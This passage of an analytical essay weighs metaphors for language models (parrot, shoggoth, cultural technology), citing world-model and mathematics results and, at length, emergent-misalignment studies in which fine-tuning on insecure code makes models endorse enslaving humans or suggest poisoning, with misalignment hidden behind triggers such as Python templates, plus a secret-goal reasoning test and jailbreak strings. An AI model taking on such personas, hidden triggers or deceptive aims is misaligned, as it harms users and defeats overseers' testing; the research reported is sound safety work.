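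"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" advises developers to weigh environmental impact first and to collect only as much training text as they can document. Someone who thinks that language models understand everything they read could accept both recommendations, because neither depends on the parrot metaphor.

### From description to insult

In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The American Dialect Society named "stochastic parrot" its AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT".

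Altman's joke implies that if people also just recombine words they have heard, being a stochastic parrot doesn't rule out intelligence. Bender objected in an October 2024 interview, published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025). She thought Altman was belittling people to make bigger claims for the machines. She said that people who know a language always experience its form and meaning together, whereas a model's training data consists only of form.

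Bender is right that the joke doesn't show that models understand anything. But it does show that calling them stochastic parrots isn't enough. Critics also have to explain what people have that models lack, and why lacking it should affect what models can do. The octopus argument is at least an attempt to explain this.

In the same interview Bender said that the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, was a better source for the metaphor than the bird, since real parrots "undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind". She also disliked how people had turned the phrase into an insult, first against AI and then against each other. She answered the objection that models write sentences nobody has written before by pointing to the word "stochastic", which she said means that the model parrots things back, but not word for word.

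She recalled, too, that the authors had felt unsure of this part of the paper. In 2020 most language models were parts of larger systems. In speech recognition, for instance, the model picked the most likely of several possible transcripts, and the speaker supplied the information. Models that wrote whole texts for people to read were still unusual.

Bender's central claim is about meaning. She does not assert the popular idea that a model can only repeat its training text. But her side did make some predictions about what models could do, including two in the 2020 paper that anyone could check.

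### Three plus five, and the bear

Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", and it failed to continue them correctly. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only on text. Their prediction failed within months, when OpenAI published GPT-3. It was a pure language model with no post-training, and its largest version was already good at three-digit subtraction.

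The same result counts against a remark Bender made in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she told the audience that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that they might as well ask a Magic 8 ball. Random guessing would get about one three-digit subtraction in a thousand right.

Perhaps she meant only that the model is trained to produce likely words, which sometimes happen to be true. But even a pure text predictor doesn't really get sums right by chance, because it learns from printed sums, and most of those are right.

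In the other test, Bender and Koller told GPT-2 that a bear was chasing them and that they had only some sticks. It replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots typically advise not running, backing away slowly and holding up the sticks to look bigger.

A defender of the octopus argument could answer that the web is full of leaflets about bears, while the octopus had only heard two people chatting. A model might be repeating a leaflet's advice without connecting the word "stick" to any actual stick. That is a reasonable reply, and it makes the bear a bad test of meaning. But the prediction that a system without access to meaning would have no useful advice to give still fails, because A has the sticks and can connect the word to them herself.

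### A board inside the network

The 2021 paper's claim that language models lack "any model of the world" is easier to test, because researchers can look for one. A world model is an internal representation of how things are, rather than a record of which words go together. The best-known search for one used the board game Othello.

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so players have to know what is on the board to know where they can move. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on records of millions of games, each a list of the squares played, such as "E3, D3, C4". They trained it only to predict the next square and never gave it the rules or the state of the board.

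Othello-GPT, a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, learned to name legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01%. Memory doesn't explain this, because when the training data left out every game that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games, the network still did almost perfectly on games that began that way.

Next they trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% when applied to a network with random weights. This was suggestive, but a probe can find information that the network never uses.

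Li and colleagues then changed the network's activity until the probe read, say, a white disc as black. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. If it was only following patterns in lists of squares, its predictions should have stayed roughly the same or turned into nonsense. Measured against the legal moves on the altered board, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the change and 0.12 after. The method worked just as well for boards that no real game could reach, which the network can't have learned about from any record.

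Li later compared the network to a crow that listens through a window to people playing Othello indoors and calls out legal moves. Someone looks outside and finds two kinds of seeds on the sill, laid out like the pieces on the board. When they swap one of the seeds, the crow calls a different move, so this crow is doing more than repeating what it has heard.

Anthropic researchers did a similar experiment on a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rather than an Othello network. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Before it answered "Austin", its activity contained features for Texas, which the question hadn't mentioned. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

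### Good predictions from a bad map

Other experiments show how incomplete these internal models can be. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions very well. If it had learned Newton's law of gravity to do this, a little extra training should have enabled it to predict the forces on the planets too.

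The forces it gave made no physical sense. In Newton's law, the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the square of the distance between them. When Vafa and colleagues looked for the formula that best fitted the network's answers, they got a strange formula that changed with each sample of solar systems. They also found that networks trained on Othello tended to treat different board positions as the same if they allowed the same next moves.

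The earlier paper *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa and others, 2024) tested a network on taxi directions in New York. The network gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by its answers included streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its success rate fell from almost 100% to 67%.

These results are more compatible than the argument about them suggests. Training a network to predict preserves whatever helps it predict. Nearly the whole Othello board matters for deciding which moves are legal, so keeping track of the board helps a network predict legal moves. Planets follow smooth curves, and one can continue a curve without knowing why the planet moves that way. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them.

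The claim that language models have no model of the world is therefore wrong. A weaker claim, that good predictions don't guarantee a good model of the world, looks correct. The weaker claim is more useful to people who rely on these systems, because a flawed model of the world may cause no errors until conditions change.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Like the autocomplete metaphor, the popular version of the parrot metaphor implies that a language model can't go beyond its training text. In 2026, some very strong counterexamples to that prediction appeared in mathematics.

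One was about how many pairs of points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Three points give at most three such pairs, in an equilateral triangle, and four points give at most five. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points, the maximum grows only barely faster than the number of points. More precisely, for any positive number *ε*, however small, the maximum for *n* points should stay below *n*^(1 + *ε*) once *n* is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

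The second result concerned the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2. The permanent replaces the minus sign with a plus, giving 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. For a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, both are sums of about 2.4 billion billion products. The determinant has a shortcut that needs only a few thousand multiplications. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and computer scientists had been trying since the late 1970s to prove that none exists. This conjecture is known as VP ≠ VNP.

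On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of it, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

Bender and colleagues argue that a model's text seems coherent because people are so ready to find meaning in it. That explains well why A liked the octopus's reply about the catapult. But the coherence of these proofs doesn't depend on a generous reader, because Lean rejects a fluent argument with a gap in it just as it rejects gibberish.

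The proofs are recombinations in the sense that they use known symbols and methods, but so is every proof ever written. If "recombination" is read that broadly, the prediction is too vague to test. The narrower version, which did rule something out, has failed.

### What no score could settle

Bender and Koller's octopus resembles an older thought experiment, the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese questions by following a rulebook. He argued that the answers could be perfect and the person still wouldn't understand them. No test result could count against this argument, because Searle assumed perfect results from the start. A test could count against Bender and Koller's argument, because they expected a good enough one to expose the octopus.

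Now that models pass so many of the tests, only the part of the parrot metaphor that resembles Searle's argument remains. It includes at least two claims. One is that a model has no communicative intent, so nobody is sorry when it writes "I'm sorry for the delay". The other is that its words don't refer to anything for the model itself. Neither a proof nor an exam result will settle these questions, so people who say that VP ≠ VNP has refuted the parrot on this point are claiming too much.

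The argument for the second claim has weakened, however, because training has changed. Bender (2024) restated the argument: "What's not in the training data can't be ‘learned’ by the model." In 2020 the training data was text. Developers now also train models on images and reward them when programs they have written run correctly, which gives the models information about what programs do as well as what they look like. Under the exception that Bender and Koller allowed, a system trained this way could learn some meaning. A critic may reply that images and test results reach the model as numbers, so they too are only form. But visual information reaches the brain as electrical pulses, and few people conclude from this that humans cannot see.

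A footnote in the 2021 paper suggests recognising intent by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what the system writes. When a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's invented refund rule, the airline became accountable for what the chatbot wrote, but nothing inside the model changed. Accountability is well worth insisting on, but we learn very little about the machine from knowing who has to pay for its errors.

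People can also find meaning in a text without an author's intent behind it. An essay in Startwords, a digital humanities journal, points out that historians find meaning in nursery rhymes, folk tales and ruins, which never had a single author with a clear purpose. Its writer was untroubled by the warning that people attribute meaning to text that nobody meant.

### The reply to the pause letter

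The parrot metaphor entered the AI safety debate most visibly in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter opened by stating that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". The first work cited in the footnote to that claim was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

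This was a strange choice of evidence, and the paper's four listed authors replied nine days later. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, traces the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". It lists three harms, quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*: the exploitation of workers together with "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

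They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, which they had suggested themselves in 2021. But they rejected its talk of "powerful digital minds". According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they thought such language exaggerates what the systems can do and deceives people into believing a sentient being produced the text. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring the harms already happening was a privilege some people didn't have.

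Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that citing someone means only that they endorse that sentence, not the whole letter. But the sentence was about human-competitive intelligence, which the cited authors considered imaginary, so his defence fails even if a citation implies only that much. Tegmark had a better case when he told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. The letter asked whether machines should be allowed to "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", and the institute's published answers to questions acknowledged discrimination, harm to workers and concentrated economic power.

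The metaphor supported only part of the authors' reply. Underpaying the people who label data would be just as wrong if the resulting model understood every word, and the 2021 paper's closing list of risks doesn't include labour. The metaphor supported the other half of the argument by making danger from the system itself seem like a fantasy, since if there is nobody behind the text, only the companies are left to worry about.

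This argument confuses the question of who should answer for the damage with the question of what the system might do when nobody is watching. Its answer to the first, that the builders should, is a good one. But the builders still need to know what the system might do, just as a dog's owner is responsible if it bites someone and still needs to know whether it bites.

In fairness, the reply to the letter about GPT-4 was written when people mostly used language models to produce text for other people to read. Nearly every harm that the 2021 paper attributes to a model's writing depends on a reader who believes the text, is hurt by it or acts on it. An agent can also cause harm by running commands that no person reads.

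### From parrot to flock

By 2026 some critics of AI had noticed this gap and tried to close it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, grants that agents work, since they write code to solve problems and keep rewriting it until it runs. He still thinks the parrot metaphor fits, and describes an agentic system as many parrots stacked into a "stochastic flock". He argues that critics can discuss what models should not do "without denying what they *can* do".

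His main worry is "slopware", software that AI produces faster than anyone can properly review it. A household budget program might work for the single man who ordered it but cause overdraft fees for a single mother. A small town might use AI to write a rubbish collection scheduler, then discover that it sends every request to a spreadsheet that it deletes each night. In a benefits office, a similar mistake could cost a retiree their income. Errors in such systems accumulate unnoticed, and when something breaks, it is hard to say who is responsible.

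This is a better position than denying that agents work, and the examples are believable, though Salvaggio keeps most of the earlier view. He writes that false statements by language models are mathematically impossible to eliminate, but the paper he links to, by Kalai and colleagues, argues that a model can avoid them by declining to answer when it is unsure. He also says that code "created without thinking" is untrustworthy until someone verifies it. That is sound advice, but it applies equally to code that a programmer thought hard about, so, as in 2021, the practical recommendation does not depend on the parrot metaphor.

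The flock metaphor leaves out persistence. Salvaggio distinguishes slopware, which disrupts things through negligence, from malware, which does so on purpose. In all his examples, the program does something stupid because nobody thought about the single mother or the spreadsheet. A careful code review would catch these mistakes, but it would help much less against an agent that writes good code to get around a restriction.

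## The language model as an alien mind

People who worry that an AI will find its way around restrictions, a risk the parrot metaphor doesn't suggest, often compare a language model to an alien mind. Such a mind might be highly intelligent but think differently from people and want different things. The best-known version of this comparison is a cartoon of a tentacled monster wearing a smiley-face mask.

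### Aliens who speak very good English

In May 2023, as news broke that he was leaving Google, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023) that it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't quite realised, because the aliens "speak very good English". The historian Yuval Noah Harari used the same image that September, arguing that people would be terrified to hear that an alien species would arrive in five years and take control of the world, even if it might also cure cancer (Fortune, 2023). By 2024 he was suggesting that "AI" should stand for "alien intelligence" because, in his view, AI depends less and less on human designs and can operate apart from human control (CleanTechnica, 2024).

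Calling a language model alien can mean that it works differently inside from a human mind, that it has motives no human would have, or that its friendly manner is a mask over something else. These claims are easy to run together, but they are independent. A calculator has a strange mechanism and no motives at all, while a human con artist has a mask and very ordinary motives. Each claim makes its own predictions:

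| Claim | What we should see | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strange mechanism | Uneven abilities, and mistakes no person would make | Failures that nobody thought to guard against |
| Strange motives | Goals unrelated to human ones | An agent that harms people for the sake of something they can't make sense of |
| Mask | A little further training exposes something very different | Good behaviour in tests that doesn't last |

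Harari's alien species is frightening mainly because it would take control. A human army could do that too, so the aliens' strangeness adds little to his argument.

### The monster with the smiley face

The monster in the cartoon is a shoggoth, a shapeless creature from Lovecraft's fiction. According to Know Your Meme, the earliest known version dates from December 30, 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out. One Twitter user had written that people couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3 and had modified it to be understandable. Another, @TetraspaceWest, replied with a crude drawing of two shoggoths, one labeled "GPT-3" and the other, with a small smiley face on one tentacle, labeled "GPT-3 + RLHF". RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training that rewards answers people prefer.

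Goujon and Ricci, in *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, traced the meme through 1,271 posts. They found a precursor from 2015, when a Reddit user saw a many-eyed, slug-like animal made by a Google image program and asked whether the program had created a shoggoth. That user was comparing the picture to a shoggoth, whereas the monster in the 2022 drawing represents the program itself. In February 2023, another user drew a more elaborate version with a label for each stage of training. The monster's body represented the model after next-token prediction, a pinkish human face represented the model after training on sample answers, and the smiley represented RLHF. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, used this version to explain training in a series of posts that received nearly 700,000 views.

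Elon Musk posted a shoggoth too, and on May 30 the New York Times ran an article about the meme. The article opens with an AI executive in San Francisco describing a sticker on his laptop as "the most important meme in A.I." Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023) reproduces the passage. Others used the monster to represent different things, including markets.

@TetraspaceWest wanted a recognisable shorthand for something inhuman and incomprehensible, but Lovecraft's shoggoths resemble language models more closely than that description suggests. In the 1936 novella *At the Mountains of Madness*, an ancient civilisation creates shoggoths as slaves that can take any shape a job requires, and they eventually destroy it. *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think* points out that they have no voice of their own and can only imitate their makers' speech. They also go on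 carving clumsy copies of their makers' art long after the makers are dead. This imitation means that the alien metaphor partly overlaps with the parrot metaphor.

### Mistakes no person would make

The claim about mechanism is the easiest to support. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, gives some examples. Models with advanced mathematical abilities have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the r's in "strawberry", a word they receive as one or more tokens, not as letters. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the equation in its visible reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was true.

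Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. People can be talked into breaking rules, but not with strings like these.

So the metaphor correctly predicts uneven abilities and inhuman mistakes. This was still true in late 2026, when the strongest models were proving famous theorems but misreading pictures that almost anyone could read. The danger the metaphor suggests is also real, because people tend to plan for human mistakes rather than these.

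Strange mistakes are poor evidence of strange motives, though. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. A reader would need much odder evidence to conclude that the author was sending coded messages in the numbers.

### Ideas in common

The mechanism is only partly strange. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "platonic representation hypothesis", named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. They suggested that neural networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even when they learn from different kinds of data, because the data all comes from the same world.

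In one test, Huh and colleagues gave pictures to networks trained on images and the pictures' captions to language models, then compared which items each network represented as most similar. If a picture's ten nearest neighbours and its caption's ten nearest neighbours have three items in common, for example, the overlap is 0.3. Better language models had more overlap with the image networks, but it reached only about 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether that was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences.

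Clearer evidence comes from inside a single model. Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much the same features for smallness and for opposites were active each time, along with others specific to the language. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in the other languages too. It evidently had a concept of smallness that didn't belong to any one language, as a person who speaks all three presumably does.

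*Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes a "gold rush" among neuroscientists to use language models in brain research because they mimic human brain activity so well, although nobody built them to explain the brain.

None of this is very surprising, since the models learned from what people wrote and photographed. A being that had evolved on another planet might have much less in common with us. But shared concepts don't imply shared aims, since a saboteur and an engineer can have the same idea of a bridge while one wants to destroy it and the other wants it to stand.

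### Six thousand pieces of bad code

Researchers can test the claim that a model's friendliness is a mask by training a well-behaved model a little more and seeing how its behavior changes. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI did this more or less by accident.

They fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples, in this case 6,000. In each example, a user asked for ordinary code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples were only about programming.

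As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code. The researchers then asked it to rate its alignment with human values, and it gave itself 40 out of 100, so they tried other questions. It said that AIs should enslave humans, praised the Nazis, and suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who had had enough of her husband.

The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers. Most of the fine-tuned model's answers were therefore still acceptable.

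The control conditions help show what caused the change. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. So neither further training nor bad code was enough alone. It seemed to matter that the assistant covertly gave bad code to someone who hadn't asked for it. The team also tested models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. These were much less likely than the models trained on unrequested insecure code to give malicious answers to innocent questions such as "What's your wish?"

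In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later trained GPT-4.1 on the same examples as the educational control. They found that even this training led to significant misalignment when the test questions contained cues from it, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes.

Still, a small amount of narrow training did produce something very different from the usual helpful assistant, as the mask metaphor suggested it would. The metaphor also implies that what came out was alien and had been there all along.

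### A very human villain

These outputs were hardly alien. Poisoned muffins, Nazi dinner guests and plans to rule the world come from human history and stories, and there is no reason to expect a mind with inscrutable goals to care about any of them.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. They separated GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, looked for those that had become more active after the training, and turned the leading candidates up and down to see which affected the model's behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", responded most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically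 evil character, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better.

Several other important features related to sarcasm. In some models with visible reasoning, the reasoning included a name for the model's role, such as a "bad boy persona".

In Wang and colleagues' explanation, a model learns to imitate all sorts of characters, including bad ones, while learning to predict text. If developers then train it on bad advice, the quickest way to make that advice more probable is to strengthen a character who would give it. But that character would do a lot of other things too, so the model picks up the whole personality.

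Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of such characters. They found similar features in four openly available models and searched a million web documents for text that activated them. They repeatedly found stories of villains and domination. In one model, amplifying a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after bad training.

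However, this explanation is incomplete. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the villain stories, the models did not reliably become misaligned, but they did when a language model had first rewritten the same material as questions and answers. A model probably learns little about its own role from a story about a villain and much more from an answer in the assistant's place. The phrasing may matter too.

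Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that a model trained on insecure code not only takes on a villainous character but also loses some of its ability to play any character with subtlety. They had models play 100 different characters and answer a questionnaire about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose one of the two extremes 19% of the time before further training, 48% after training on secure code, and 73% after training on insecure code. The models trained on insecure code also contradicted themselves more when they answered the same question again in the same character. They still did about as well on a general knowledge test, so they hadn't become worse at everything.

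Outside the laboratory, xAI's chatbot Grok briefly called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments, as Anthropic recalls in an article on controlling such traits. That is another villain nobody needed a telescope to find. (Microsoft's Bing chatbot had alarmed its users in early 2023 with behaviour that also seemed to come from fiction.)

### Was the villain there all along?

Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse harmful requests. If friendliness were a mask over a villain, this version should already have behaved like one. It had some serious faults, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users, but it wasn't malicious across the board. After training on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did after the same training. So leaving out the safety training was not enough to bring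 out the villain, while training on bad advice brought it out in both versions.

The villain persona also seemed easy to remove. After a model had been trained on insecure code, training it on 120 examples of secure code cut its misaligned answers to about 0.1%. But this may not have removed the misalignment completely. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 harmless conversations, and the models then did well on the usual questions. When they were asked to format their answers as Python code, the misalignment came back.

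There was a villain behind a mask in that experiment, but the researchers had put both there, and it was still a human kind of villain.

A raw text predictor will continue a good person's words as readily as a villain's, so the shoggoth cartoon would be more accurate if it showed the body as a crowd rather than a monster.

### Who is playing the part?

This is close to the main rival view, that a language model plays human characters. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as role-playing, using a game of twenty questions as an example. A person who thinks of an object at the start is committed to it, but a model may not have settled on one even if its reply states that it has. Like an improviser, it has to stay consistent with the scene so far. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits all the previous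 replies.

Marks and colleagues developed this into the persona selection model. In their view, next-token prediction teaches a model many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users mostly interact with that character. This explains why Claude sometimes writes "our ancestors" when discussing why humans crave sugar, and why a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

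It also explains a result with Claude Opus 4. When researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning, with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Nothing in its training would have rewarded that goal. Even this alien goal likely came from the famous paperclip thought experiment, which people invented and discussed at length in the text the model learned from.

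But we can't tell from a human-like character what kind of system produces it. An actor can play Hamlet well without wanting to avenge anyone, and, as Marks and colleagues point out, could also use the role for his own ends by making Hamlet call for higher pay for actors. They describe a range of possibilities, with the shoggoth at one end, which has its own aims and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those aims. At the other end, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own.

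Between these they describe a "router", a simple mechanism that selects which character to play. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob would be telling the truth and Alice would not be involved, but the user would still be deceived, and studying either character would not reveal the deception.

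Some evidence counts against a strong version of the shoggoth metaphor, in which an alien agent with its own plans is behind the Assistant. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting of a chat, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as text in a data file and filled in the rest of the file. An agent with its own plans would presumably have acted on them when it wasn't playing the Assistant. However, the Assistant's preferences can affect what the model writes for other characters. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which the user was about to report a coin flip, where heads meant a probability problem and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was writing the user's words. The model it was built from, before post-training, showed no such bias.

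Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles the matter. That is fair, but some versions of the shoggoth claim are too vague for any evidence to settle, such as one that treats good behaviour as the mask and bad behaviour as the mask slipping. The claim becomes testable when someone says which further training or unusual situation should bring out the hidden aims.

The prediction of strange motives has failed so far for the models in these studies, with two qualifications. First, the tests of emergent misalignment are designed to detect malice that a grader can recognise, so they might miss an aim that no human would think of. Second, reward can create goals without human characters to imitate, as in networks that learned chess and Go entirely by playing. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could make models less like characters, although they had seen no sign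 of this during 2025.

### Hidden aims

The alien metaphor suggests a risk of losing control to a system that behaves well only until it no longer has to. Unlike the parrot and autocomplete metaphors, it at least allows for an agent that keeps working towards something its owners never wanted. It also supports the good advice not to take a system's pleasant manner as proof that it is safe.

The experiments on conditional misalignment show how much that advice is needed, because a developer could easily test a model without thinking of the prompts that reveal its misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of one-fifth insecure code and four-fifths harmless conversation. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, but 22.3% were when they asked it to put its answers in a Python template. Another model had learned from recipes that were poisonous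 if they contained fish and safe otherwise. None of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

More thorough training in good behaviour may help less than one would hope. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models that started out better aligned worsened more when researchers trained them on insecure code.

The metaphor is less helpful for deciding what to look for. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. Hinton has a similar worry, although he compares AI systems to aliens. He told 60 Minutes in October 2023 that they would be good at manipulating people because they would have learned from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli, according to Fortune (2023). An alien would not have learned from human writing. The announcement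 of his lecture *Living with Alien Beings* calls it a "crazy idea" that language models are only stochastic parrots. It also disputes the view that AI systems can't have genuine desires, but such desires could be entirely recognisable to humans.

If models do draw on characters in their training text, the stories people tell about AI can affect how they behave. The text presumably now includes cartoons of AI as a monster in a smiley mask. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to a model's early training text made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. They recommend giving models better role models than HAL 9000.

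### Nothing like a visitor from space

The alien metaphor can also make studying a language model seem pointless. Goujon and Ricci observe that, in the meme, shoggoths and language models are alike in that humans cannot understand them. This is partly true. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

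Researchers don't yet fully understand language models, but that doesn't mean the models are beyond understanding. Researchers can read every number in a language model, record the activity of every component and change any of them to see what happens. Quanta Magazine (2025) compares this to having a perfect map of someone's brain with an electrode on each neuron, but adds that these numbers don't amount to an explanation. In an interview reported by Futurism, Josh Batson of Anthropic calls the work "a biological type of analysis", unlike mathematics or physics, and biologists have learned a great deal about creatures that nobody designed.

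Language models also differ from a visitor from space in that their developers have a complete record of their training, which is useful. Wang and colleagues could recognise a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o from the kind of text that activated it, because the persona was learned from human material. They then used the feature as a warning sign. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already substantially more active, while the model still scored zero on their test of misaligned behaviour.

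## The language model as a library or a market

A language model learns facts, and the characters it plays, from what people have written. Some researchers conclude that it should be compared to the institutions people have built to store and organise what they know, such as libraries, markets and government offices. They think it is a mistake to compare it to any mind, even an alien one.

### Stone soup and card catalogues

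The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models "cultural technologies". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a passage from her essay "Stone Soup AI" that groups them with writing, print, libraries, search engines and Wikipedia, all of which give people access to what other people know. The title comes from a folk tale in which travellers offer to make soup from a stone and get the villagers to add the vegetables. In AI, the stone is the algorithm, and the villagers are the people who wrote the training text and rated the answers.

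The statistician Cosma Shalizi took up the idea in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). People pass on all technologies, but cultural technologies, such as printing and sound recording, change how people pass things on. Shalizi argues that asking a chatbot to write a job application puts someone in touch with the people who wrote thousands of earlier applications, much as a card catalogue puts a reader in touch with people who wrote books.

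The likeness is real, but a catalogue card leads to a particular book and author, whereas a chatbot blends the old letters into a new one. People with access to a model's internals can trace some of the influences, as Shalizi notes, but the applicant can't.

### Older shoggoths

Markets also condense what people know. In *Shoggoths amongst us*, Farrell (2023) gives the example of car battery manufacturers, who don't need to understand lithium mining because they can learn what they need to know from the price of lithium. Bureaucracies simplify the world with categories, and elections do it with votes.

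Farrell, a political scientist, and Shalizi used this idea to reinterpret the shoggoth, the monster in the cartoon about chatbots. Language Log's *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence* quotes their June 2023 essay in the *Economist*, which argued that the market system, bureaucracy and electoral democracy are shoggoths that people have lived among for centuries. Nobody can fully understand any of them, yet they are made of human knowledge and decisions. On this view, the monster behind the chatbot's mask is everything people have written, seen from the outside. In Three-Toed Sloth's *On Shoggothim* (2023), Shalizi called language models "recent and still-minor members" of the shoggoth family.

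Seth, a reader of Language Log, objected that people who fear AI imagine something that could exist without humanity, and a market couldn't. Another reader replied that the comparison was meant to deny that AI could do so. That is a fair reading of Farrell and Shalizi, but it doesn't settle whether they are right. Language models still depend on people for chips and electricity. But an AI agent can work for hours without anyone taking part, while a market needs traders, though some of them are now programs.

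In March 2025, Farrell and Shalizi joined Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans to make the full argument in *Science*. Their paper, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, calls the debate about models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". If the comparison holds, language models should pass on and rearrange what people know without discovering much themselves, and making them bigger won't turn them into agents. Their harms should resemble those of print, markets and bureaucracies, which spread misinformation, put people out of work and moved power from some groups to others.

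### The ruler and the teapot

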